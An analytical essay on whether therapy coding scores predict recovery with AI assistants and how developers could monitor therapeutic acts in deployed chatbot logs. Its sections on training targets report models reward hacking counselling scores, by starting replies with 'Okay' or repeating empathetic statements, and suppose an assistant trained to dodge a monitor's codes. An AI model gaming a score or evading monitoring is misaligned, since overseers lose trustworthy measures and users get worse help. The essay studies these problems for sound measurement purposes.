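Recent studies offer little evidence that following a treatment more closely leads to better results. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy*, a 2025 meta-analysis of trials comparing humanistic therapy with other therapies, found that how closely therapists followed a treatment did not affect how the treatments compared. ConsultantLive's *Study finds no link between therapist CBT skill and patient outcomes* reports on a December 2024 study of CBT in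 routine psychiatric care. The study found no support for the idea that using more CBT techniques, or making a few of the therapists more competent, would affect patients' outcomes.

*Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) measured a single act, the therapist's use of empathic reflections. Across 43 samples, this had virtually no relation to effectiveness, either within the session or at the end of treatment.

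*Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) covers 62 studies of adherence, competence and "integrity", which combines the first two with evidence that the treatment differs from others. It also summarises earlier meta-analyses by Webb and colleagues (2010) and Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues (2014), and one on children and adolescents, *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis* (Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar, 2019). Fluckiger (2018) reports on 295 studies of the therapeutic alliance, with more than 30,000 patients.

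| Year | Meta-analysis | Measure | Correlation with outcome | Variation in outcome it accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Elliott and colleagues | Empathic reflections | About 0 | About 0% |
| 2022 | Power and colleagues | Adherence | Not significant | – |
| 2022 | Power and colleagues | Competence | 0.17 | 3% |
| 2022 | Power and colleagues | Integrity | 0.15 or 0.23 | 2% or 5% |
| 2019 | Collyer and colleagues | Adherence (young people) | 0.10 | 1% |
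| 2018 | Elliott and colleagues | Empathy | 0.28 | 8% |
| 2018 | Fluckiger | Alliance | 0.28 | 8% |
| 2014 | Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues | Competence (CBT) | 0.24 | 6% |
| 2010 | Webb and colleagues | Adherence | 0.02 (not significant) | Under 1% |
| 2010 | Webb and colleagues | Competence | 0.07 (not significant) | Under 1% |

The 2022 figure for competence is less reliable than it looks. Power and colleagues found the link only in studies that did not account for patients sharing a therapist. Some therapists get better results than others for reasons that may have little to do with technique, and those studies could not separate these reasons from competence. The higher figure for integrity comes from studies that did account for shared therapists, but it is very uncertain, with a range of 0.01 to 0.43.

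The difference between empathy and reflections matters most when coding an assistant's conversations. Empathy, as people rate it, predicts outcome about as well as anything in the table, but reflections, which therapists use to express empathy, do not. Elliott and colleagues' 2023 paper argues for studying whether a reflection comes when the client has offered an opening, and whether the therapist adjusts it after the client confirms or corrects it. A count of reflections doesn't measure either. Several of the models in earlier sections reflected more than human therapists did, but this evidence gives no reason to expect better results from them.

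A fidelity scale may measure therapy even if its scores predict outcomes weakly. If nearly all the therapists in a study follow the manual, their small differences cannot predict much. Therapists may also use more techniques with clients who are struggling, which would make technique look useless or even harmful. And competence may matter mostly at the extremes. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* describes a study in which outcomes did not rise steadily with competence, but the top 10% of therapists had better results and the bottom 10% had the worst.

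A score could identify therapy perfectly without predicting who recovers, because therapy still counts as therapy when it fails. Predicting recovery matters more when someone uses the score to claim that an assistant is helping people.

### Scores and recovery with AI

Rollwage and colleagues also analysed 19,674 transcripts from 8,920 people who used Limbic's app. Some used it as a publicly available wellbeing app in North America, and others used it alongside a human therapist as patients in NHS Talking Therapies, England's public therapy service. The reasoning layer does little during open conversation and most during structured therapeutic sessions, so users' exposure to it varied. According to Limbic's press release *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, 51.7% of users with the highest exposure recovered, compared with 32.8% of those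 with lower exposure. The follow-up lasted about ten weeks.

This difference does not show that the layer caused the recovery, because people who complete structured sessions may be more motivated or have problems that suit CBT. Suppose that committed users recover 70% of the time and casual ones 20%, whatever the software does. If 63% of the high-exposure group and 26% of the other group were committed, their recovery rates would be 51.5% and 33%, almost exactly what Limbic reports.

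Greater exposure to the layer was associated with both higher clinical quality scores and recovery, but that does not establish that the quality scores predicted who recovered. A team from Limbic, which sells the product, led the study. The randomised comparison of CTRS scores is much stronger evidence than the recovery figures, but it concerns how the sessions were conducted, not whether anyone recovered.

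Hull and colleagues' pilot came closer to testing whether techniques predict recovery. They followed 299 US adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety, 286 of whom allowed the researchers to code their conversations. For the first six weeks, the researchers compared the techniques each person received in a two-week window with that person's symptoms at the end of it. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that people's symptoms were not detectably lower when they had received more of a technique than usual.

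Each person contributed at most three windows, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Ash may also have used more techniques when someone got worse, which would hide a benefit. Hull and colleagues checked for this and found that a given person did not get detectably more clinical content after a bad fortnight, although people with more severe depression did get more than others.

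As in human therapy, the relationship predicted symptoms better than the techniques did. Users who rated their alliance with Ash higher in week 2 had milder symptoms in week 6, and the alliance accounted for 9% of the variation in depression and 11% in anxiety. Some of them may have rated Ash highly because they were already feeling better.

Average depression and anxiety fell substantially by week 10 (d = 0.93 and 0.79), although the researchers classed 57% of participants as non-responders. There was no control group, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement was due to Ash. Three of the five authors are current or former employees of Slingshot AI, the fourth holds advisor shares in it, and the fifth has received a research grant from it. The finding on techniques is somewhat more credible because a positive result would have been better publicity for the company.

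### Whether a machine's reflection is the same act

Suppose a woman writes that her father no longer recognises her, and the reply is "You miss him, even though he's still here." A rater would code this reply as a complex reflection whether a therapist or an assistant wrote it, but the code may not mean the same thing in both cases.

The case for treating them alike is that a reflection works through what the reader does with it. She can compare it with what she feels, correct it and go on to say something she had not put into words before. Schuster, Plessen and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Coming* (2026), cite extensive evidence for self-help and online programmes without a therapist, and conclude that some engaged patients may improve meaningfully with AI. They think a system can engage people without full human experience. In Fluckiger's figures, alliance also predicts outcome about as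 well in internet-based therapy as face to face (0.275 and 0.278), so sharing a room seems unnecessary.

But a therapist's reflection is also evidence that a particular person has listened. The woman may value the sentence partly because someone gave her his attention and will remember her father next week. Schuster and colleagues raise the objection that AI systems remain tools and do not create the commitment that arises between two people. They expect treatment involving a human therapist to keep its advantage on average for the foreseeable future. They also argue that even a system that could conduct therapy on its own with high fidelity would not automatically be fully effective.

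I think the code can be applied to a language model because it depends only on the words. The correlations found with human therapists cannot, because they depend on what else tends to come with the coded behavior. A human therapist who reflects well is usually paying attention, and is therefore likely to notice other things, such as that the client has stopped eating. A language model can reflect well and still miss the next problem entirely. If it validates people in nearly every segment, as Ash did, validation cannot help predict which of them will recover.

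Researchers could test part of this by giving people identical replies and telling some that a person wrote them and others that an AI did. If people respond less fully when they think an AI wrote the replies, then a reply with the same code has less effect on them. Researchers could also run a longer study to check whether a given score predicts the same amount of improvement with human therapists as with AI.

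### When the score becomes a training target

A score is better evidence when nobody has trained the assistant to raise it. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies, a scoring program rates them, and training makes replies like the higher-rated ones more likely. If the program gives higher ratings to replies with some harmless habit, the habit can spread until the score no longer measures what it did before, which researchers call reward hacking.

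Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) observed reward hacking in counselling in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They work at Sword Health, the company behind most of *Move by Move*. They trained a model to write a counsellor's next reply, using a scoring program that had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. The program's scores rose throughout training, but the model's result on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and had fallen to 3.37 by the end. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. A rater who saw only one such reply would have no reason to mark it down for that.

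The researchers then had another model read samples of the replies during training and write penalties for habits that the scoring program seemed to favour. With these penalties, the counselling model ended at 3.80 on the benchmark, although it scored lower with the original program. The benchmark also only estimates quality, but here a lower score from the original program went with what looked like better counselling.

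Written criteria have similar problems. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a model for medical consultations against a list of criteria, and the model's score improved. When two other AI judges compared answers without the list, both preferred the model without this training, one in about two thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. *Doctor-R1* (2025) reports that another medical model, early in training, sometimes repeated empathetic statements to raise its empathy score while giving little information. A coder counting therapeutic acts could easily mistake this repetition for a more therapeutic conversation.

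Training on a score does not always spoil it, since clinicians confirmed most of the gains from training on the CTRS in *TherapyGym*. But *TherapyGym* trained only on the nine skills on which humans agreed at least moderately, apparently leaving out guided discovery and CBT techniques. This was sensible, because training on unreliable scores would mostly add noise. It also means the model got no direct reward for two of the skills that best distinguish CBT from a friendly, organised conversation.

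If a developer has trained a general-purpose assistant on a therapy scale, the assistant's high scores on that scale are weaker evidence of skill, though the training itself is evidence about the developer's purpose. Researchers should use a scheme that wasn't used in training and have clinicians check some of the conversations. If they don't know what the developer trained the assistant on, they can at least compare many replies and look for a phrase or technique that recurs whatever the user says.

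## Monitoring deployed general-purpose models

Outside researchers can collect an assistant's replies, but only its developer can see what it writes to all its users. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used their logs to publish counts of the topics people raise, the kind of help they want and signs that they may be in danger. None of these counts is based on a psychotherapy coding scheme.

### What developers count

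Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) examined about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025 to find "affective" ones, in which people turn to Claude out of emotional or psychological need. These include interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship and romantic or sexual roleplay. After excluding requests for content, such as blog posts and stories, it found 131,484 affective conversations, or 2.9% of the total.

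Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) defines one of its categories, "psychotherapy or counseling", broadly enough to cover both dysfunctional ways of thinking and ordinary marital or career problems. A small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read each transcript and selected every category that applied. It classified conversations by topic and purpose, so a conversation could count as counselling even if Claude replied only with a list of phone numbers.

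Three human raters checked Claude's labels on 100 conversations that users had agreed to share. They agreed with Claude on the type of conversation 84.3% of the time, but Anthropic did not correct this figure for chance agreement. Anthropic does not describe the raters as clinicians.

"Pushback" is the study's closest measure of a therapeutic act, and it occurred in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations. But pushback includes both refusing to give dangerous weight-loss advice and questioning a user's harsh view of herself, and only the second would count as a challenge in a coding scheme.

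*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's main usage study, sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. GPT-5-mini assigned each message to one of 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages as context. "Relationships and Personal Reflection" accounted for 1.9% of messages, which would be about 50 million a day at the June 2025 volume of 2.6 billion. Health and self-care form a separate topic, so this figure might not include questions about panic attacks.

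Chatterji and colleagues compared the model's labels with human labels on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They used 149 conversations, according to *How People Use ChatGPT*, Thoughtful Technologist's commentary on the study. At a rate of 1.9%, about three of those would be on relationships and personal reflection, far too few to test that label.

OpenAI counts risks separately. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes taxonomies, which are detailed guides to signs of danger and to the responses the company wants. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic added a count of people asking what they should do in their own lives.

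| Study | What it counts | Share | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2025 | Affective conversations | 2.9% of conversations | 84.3% agreement on type |
| Chatterji and colleagues, September 2025 | Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% of messages | Human labels on public chats |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users, 0.01% of messages | Experts reviewed the definitions |
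| OpenAI, October 2025 | Signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of weekly users, 0.05% of messages | Experts reviewed the definitions |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% of weekly users, 0.03% of messages | Experts reviewed the definitions |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Requests for personal guidance | About 6% of conversations | Staff checked a small subset |

The two Anthropic figures do not show that personal use doubled in a year, because the later one includes decisions about money, law and careers, and Anthropic filtered that sample for unique users. OpenAI's shares are small, but 0.15% of the 700 million weekly users that Chatterji and colleagues reported for July 2025 is about a million people.

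OpenAI also reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a model's response was desirable. This figure does not measure how accurately OpenAI's system finds the conversations.

System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, mostly report tests run before release. The main measure in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* is whether a reply avoids content that OpenAI's policies forbid, so a cold but harmless reply could pass. OpenAI explains in its GPT-5.1 card that such tests use conversations close to a worst case, while measurements on live traffic can show how common a risk is. Anthropic reports in its Claude Sonnet 5 card that the model responds to prompts about user wellbeing much as earlier models did. It runs its suicide and self-harm tests without the standing instructions that Claude receives in the app, so the results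 may differ from what users get.

### The 187,000 donated histories

Outside researchers can study real use if people donate their chats. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) covers 187,093 conversations from 766 people in the US, UK and Canada. Each person completed the PHQ-8, an eight-question measure of depression symptoms over the past two weeks. The researchers compared the 195 people who scored 10 or more, the threshold for moderate symptoms, with the 571 who scored lower.

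| Measure | Lower symptoms | Higher symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Conversations between 23:00 and 04:59 | 9.7% | 14.2% |
| Conversations seeking support | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| Health exchanges in which ChatGPT suggested a professional | 16.0% | 16.9% |

The support-seeking figures are much higher than the share across all use because they come from a subset in which half the conversations were about health. The last row is the most relevant to monitoring. People with more symptoms sought support about twice as often, but ChatGPT referred them to professionals at almost the same rate as people with fewer symptoms. Sehgal and colleagues suggest that a person's need may look ordinary in any one turn and be visible only across their conversation history.

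The chat histories were little help in identifying who was depressed. The best model flagged 49% of the people with higher scores, and 34% of those it flagged had them. Picking people at random would have been right 25% of the time. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that this performance is too weak to justify screening people from their private chats.

The study did not code therapeutic acts either. GPT-4o-mini labelled topics, disclosure and what the user was seeking, and the researchers call these labels exploratory and unvalidated. A difference between the two groups can still show up despite a lot of random mislabelling, but the percentages are less certain.

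### What a topic screen misses

Coding every turn of every conversation takes a lot of work, so a monitor would probably begin by keeping only the conversations on likely topics. This filter would miss some conversations that function as therapy. In the earlier cover letter example, the man told the assistant that nobody would ever hire him, and the assistant tested that belief. Anthropic's instructions to its classifier list writing cover letters as an example of content creation, so the first step of its study would probably have removed his conversation.

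Chatterji and colleagues' method might have caught it, because they labelled individual messages. But they sampled only one message per conversation, and three of his ten expressed distress, so they would have had a 30% chance of drawing one of those. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of donated conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, uses the same topics but labels whole conversations from their first five exchanges, so anything the user confides later cannot affect the topic.

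Sehgal and colleagues' data give some idea of how much a screen could miss. Outside health topics, 0.6% of conversations in the lower-symptom group and 1.6% in the higher-symptom group sought support. Because there were so many of these conversations, the percentages imply that roughly three in ten support-seeking conversations across all the histories were about something other than health. The estimate is rough because the percentages give each participant equal weight, and at rates this low many of the cases could be labelling mistakes. If it is right, a coder that is given only the health conversations and finds 90% of the therapy in them would find only about 63% of the therapy in the log.

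A wider screen would catch more emotionally significant conversations. When Anthropic searched for these separately, 86% fell into at least one of its affective categories. The rest often involved medical information, dream interpretation or poetry, which Anthropic had deliberately excluded. A screen can also include conversations that don't belong, since some that Anthropic classed as counselling came from people drafting clinical documents.

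OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) acknowledges that signs of risk can be "buried within otherwise ordinary conversations". To address this, OpenAI uses "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation. OpenAI limits them to serious risks such as suicide, so they would not record that an assistant had spent three evenings talking with someone about their fear of presentations.

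### A monitoring pipeline

No developer has published a count of the therapeutic acts in its logs, but methods for producing one exist. A workable procedure would have six steps.

1. **Sample.** Draw conversations at random from a fixed period and record which ones the sample leaves out. Chatterji and colleagues excluded deleted conversations, logged-out users, people who said they were under 18 and people who had opted out of model training. If users are more likely to delete a chat about their marriage than one about a spreadsheet, the count will be too low.
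2. **Screen by topic.** Use a broad screen that includes work, relationships and health. Keep a random sample of the conversations it rejects, because nobody can otherwise tell what it missed.
3. **Code the acts.** Have an automated coder label each clause of the assistant's replies, reading the user's messages too. It should also record whether the act addresses the user's own distress and whether the user takes it up.
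4. **Combine the codes.** Apply a rule, fixed in advance, that turns the codes into a verdict on the conversation.
5. **Audit with clinicians.** Have clinicians judge samples of the flagged, unflagged and screened-out conversations without seeing the coder's verdicts.
6. **Report by model version.** Publish the corrected share for each version, with a margin of error.

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), which looked for failed conversations in WildChat, provides some evidence for separating steps 3 and 4. When two AI models judged whole transcripts directly, their kappa was 0.62. When models first tagged each turn with signals, such as the user expressing frustration, and the two judges saw only a summary of the tags, kappa rose to 0.84.

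Part of that improvement comes from both judges reading the same summary. If the tagging had missed something, neither judge could have noticed, and they would have agreed on the wrong answer. The result shows that coding first makes verdicts more consistent, but the clinicians in step 5 will need to assess whether it also makes them more accurate.

Version names need care in step 6. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the company updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in August 2026 but kept the July version in Codex, its coding tool. A report on "GPT-5.6 Sol" could therefore combine results from two models.

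### False alarms and the base rate

Suppose 2% of the 1,000,000 conversations in a log function as therapy. An automated coder flags 90% of these (a sensitivity of 0.90) and correctly leaves 95% of the rest unflagged (a specificity of 0.95).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Not therapy | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 67,000 | 933,000 | 1,000,000 |

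The coder flags 67,000 conversations, but only 27% of the flags are correct. Ordinary conversations are so common that a 5% error rate on them produces more flags than the therapeutic conversations do. Reporting the raw share of flagged conversations, 6.7%, would overstate the true share more than threefold.

False alarms make up a larger share of flagged messages as the category gets rarer. If 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimates, a detector with a specificity of 99.9% would raise about ten false alarms for every true case. OpenAI says in a footnote that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough real cases, but it does not give its system's error rates.

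If the error rates are known, a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 removes their effect:

True share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.017 ÷ 0.85, which gives the correct 2.0%.

A small error in the specificity has a large effect on the formula's result. The table keeps the flagged share at 6.7% and the sensitivity at 0.90.

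| Assumed specificity | Estimated share of therapy |
|---|---|
| 0.93 | −0.4% |
| 0.94 | 0.8% |
| 0.95 | 2.0% |
| 0.96 | 3.1% |
| 0.97 | 4.3% |

Assuming a specificity of 0.96 when it is really 0.95 would overestimate the prevalence of therapy by about half, and assuming 0.93 would produce a negative estimate. Sensitivity matters much less. Assuming 0.80 instead of 0.90 changes the estimate only from 2% to 2.3%. To measure a specificity of 0.95 to within one percentage point, clinicians would have to read about 1,800 conversations that are not therapy. Even then, the estimated prevalence could range from 0.8% to 3.1%.

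Anthropic's 2.9% is open to the same doubt. If its classifier had a sensitivity of 0.90, the true share of affective conversations would be about 2.1% at a specificity of 0.99 and about 1.0% at a specificity of 0.98. The published agreement rates are not enough to tell which estimate is closer, because they come from conversations that users chose to share, where the mix of conversations may be quite different.

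### Correcting with a clinician-coded sample

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not need a separate estimate of sensitivity or specificity. Clinicians code a random sample from the same log, and the researchers use the coder's average error in that sample to correct its count for the whole log:

True share ≈ share flagged in the whole log + average of (clinicians' verdict − coder's verdict) in the sample

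Each verdict is 1 for therapy and 0 for anything else. In a typical random sample of 2,000 conversations, clinicians would find 40 cases of therapy and the coder would flag 134, or 6.7%. The average difference between the clinicians' verdicts and the coder's is −94 ÷ 2,000, or −4.7 percentage points. Adding this to the coder's 6.7% gives a corrected rate of 2.0%.

In this example, though, the basic method is worse than ignoring the coder. Its margin of error is about ±1.0 percentage point, while the clinicians' count of 40 in 2,000 has a margin of about ±0.6 points. The coder makes so many mistakes on this rare category that correcting them adds more uncertainty than its million verdicts remove. A refined version of the method gives the coder less weight when it is inaccurate. Here the best weight is about 0.27, which reduces the margin to about ±0.5 points.

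Sampling flagged and unflagged conversations separately reduces the margin of error more. If clinicians read 1,000 of each, and the researchers weight each group by its share of the log, the margin falls to about 0.3 points for the same amount of reading. But clinicians would find only about two cases among the unflagged conversations, so the estimate of how many cases the coder missed would depend heavily on those two.

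All these methods treat the clinicians' judgments as correct. If another group of clinicians would have sorted the conversations differently, the reported uncertainty should include that disagreement too.

### How accurate a monitor has to be

A coder that is good enough for one purpose can be useless for another. Tracking a trend is the easiest, because errors that stay the same partly cancel out, so it requires stable error rates more than low ones. If therapy rose from 2% to 3% of conversations, the coder in the example would flag 7.6% instead of 6.7%, and the rise would be obvious in a large sample. But if therapy stayed at 2% and the coder's specificity slipped from 0.95 to 0.94, it would flag 7.7%, which would look like a similar rise.

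To compare two model versions, researchers need the coder's error rates to be the same for both. Suppose a new version is warmer in every conversation, including technical support, and this lowers the coder's specificity from 0.95 to 0.93. The coder would flag 8.7% of its conversations, compared with 6.7% for the old version, even if both did the same amount of therapy. The two versions may also have different users, which researchers can address by giving both versions the same material. Anthropic did this in its guidance study by having newer models continue real conversations in which older ones had flattered the user.

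Simulated patients also let researchers hold the user constant. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) reports 369 sessions between six AI agents and 15 simulated patients with alcohol problems. The researchers argue that harm in therapy often builds up over many turns and may appear only after a session has ended. A monitor that scores a deployed model's conversations one at a time would miss such harm. Repeated simulated sessions are therefore a useful supplement, but they cannot show how common the harm is among real users.

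Flagging single conversations for human review requires a much more accurate coder. With the coder in the example, nearly three out of four reviews would intrude on an ordinary conversation. For 90% of the flags to be correct at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to be about 99.8%. A developer might accept many false alarms when the danger is suicide, but they seem hard to justify when the only question is whether the assistant helped someone examine a belief.

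Proving legal compliance is the hardest task because state laws on AI therapy depend largely on purpose and role, which counting an assistant's acts cannot establish. Finding no therapy in a sample is also weak evidence that an assistant never does a therapist's work. If clinicians read 3,000 random conversations and find no therapy, the true share could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 conversations in every million.

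### Who may read the conversations

The audit needed to trust the numbers conflicts with the privacy protections that developers have promised. Chatterji and colleagues removed personal details automatically and let researchers see only the final labels, so no one on the team read a message. This protects users well, but a clinician cannot correct a label without reading what the user wrote.

Anthropic's solution was to check conversations that people had sent in as feedback. Sehgal and colleagues obtained informed consent, but from a convenience sample of people who take online studies. In both cases, the people who agree may differ from those who don't. Suppose a monitor asks a random set of users for permission, and those with therapy-like conversations agree half as often as the others. If the true share of therapy-like conversations is 2%, clinicians would find therapy in about 1% of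 what they read, and prediction-powered inference would reproduce the error.

Asking for permission is still the best option, provided the developer reports how many people refused. The developer could also compare the automated labels for people who agreed and people who refused, without anyone reading the conversations of those who refused, and reweight the sample if the labels differ.

Linking a person's conversations over months, as Sehgal and colleagues did with volunteers, would let a monitor detect more, but it would also create something close to a mental health record. The developer doesn't need to identify users to estimate prevalence.

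### Drift and languages

The assistant, the coder and the users will all change over any long series of measurements. OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be directly comparable with past ones because its taxonomies and tools keep changing. When a developer replaces its coder, it can have the old and new versions code the same month of conversations and publish both results. Otherwise readers cannot tell a change in behaviour from a change in measurement.

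The human-coded material used for checking also becomes outdated. The WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and involve GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Potts and Sudhof had newer models answer 2,000 of the same opening messages, but stopped after one reply because they did not trust simulated users to continue the conversations. Most items in a coding scheme cannot be judged from one reply. Potts and Sudhof also suspect that their method worked partly because the coding models were far more capable than the models they coded, an advantage a developer lacks when it uses its newest model to monitor that same model.

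Much of the evidence comes only from English conversations. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) limited its results to conversations in English, and Potts and Sudhof kept only the 46% of WildChat that was in English. If a coder had a specificity of 0.95 in English and 0.90 in Portuguese, and therapy made up 2% of conversations in both, it would flag 6.7% of the English conversations and 11.6% of the Portuguese ones. Portuguese speakers would then appear to use the assistant for therapy far more than English speakers do. A separate clinician audit for each major language would prevent this, but it would multiply the cost.

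### Training an assistant to avoid the codes

Developers can use what they find in their logs to train later models. In its guidance study, Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic, or too ready to agree and praise, in 25% of conversations about relationships. It then built training scenarios from the patterns it had seen, and the rate in relationship guidance halved from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of the drop was due to the new training data.

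The same process could work against users if the monitor counted therapeutic acts. Anthropic states that it does not intend Claude to diagnose people, give them therapy or recommend treatments. A company that has such a policy and must consider laws against AI therapy has a reason to want a low count. It could train its assistant to stop reflecting users' feelings and testing their beliefs. The sleepless woman would then read "I'm sorry you're struggling. Please consider talking to a professional," and the monitor would record an improvement. The assistant might also learn to offer the same exercise in words that the coder does not recognise, which would lower the count even though users still received the exercise. None of the developers' reports shows that this has happened.

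People who study these systems disagree about what an assistant should do when someone wants emotional support. OpenAI believes that ChatGPT can give people a supportive space and also guide them to friends, family or professionals. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, advises teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support, arguing that a general-purpose assistant cannot reliably judge when to inform, listen or refer. Clinicians disagreed on about a quarter of the responses they rated for OpenAI. Regulators have not set a target, since neither Illinois nor Nevada defines therapy by a score.

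Avoidance is easier to detect if a monitor reports what distressed users receive as well as counting therapeutic acts. If reflections and belief-testing fall while referrals rise and users' messages stay much the same, the assistant has changed how it responds to the same need. Clinicians should also read some of the conversations in which a distressed user got no codable support.
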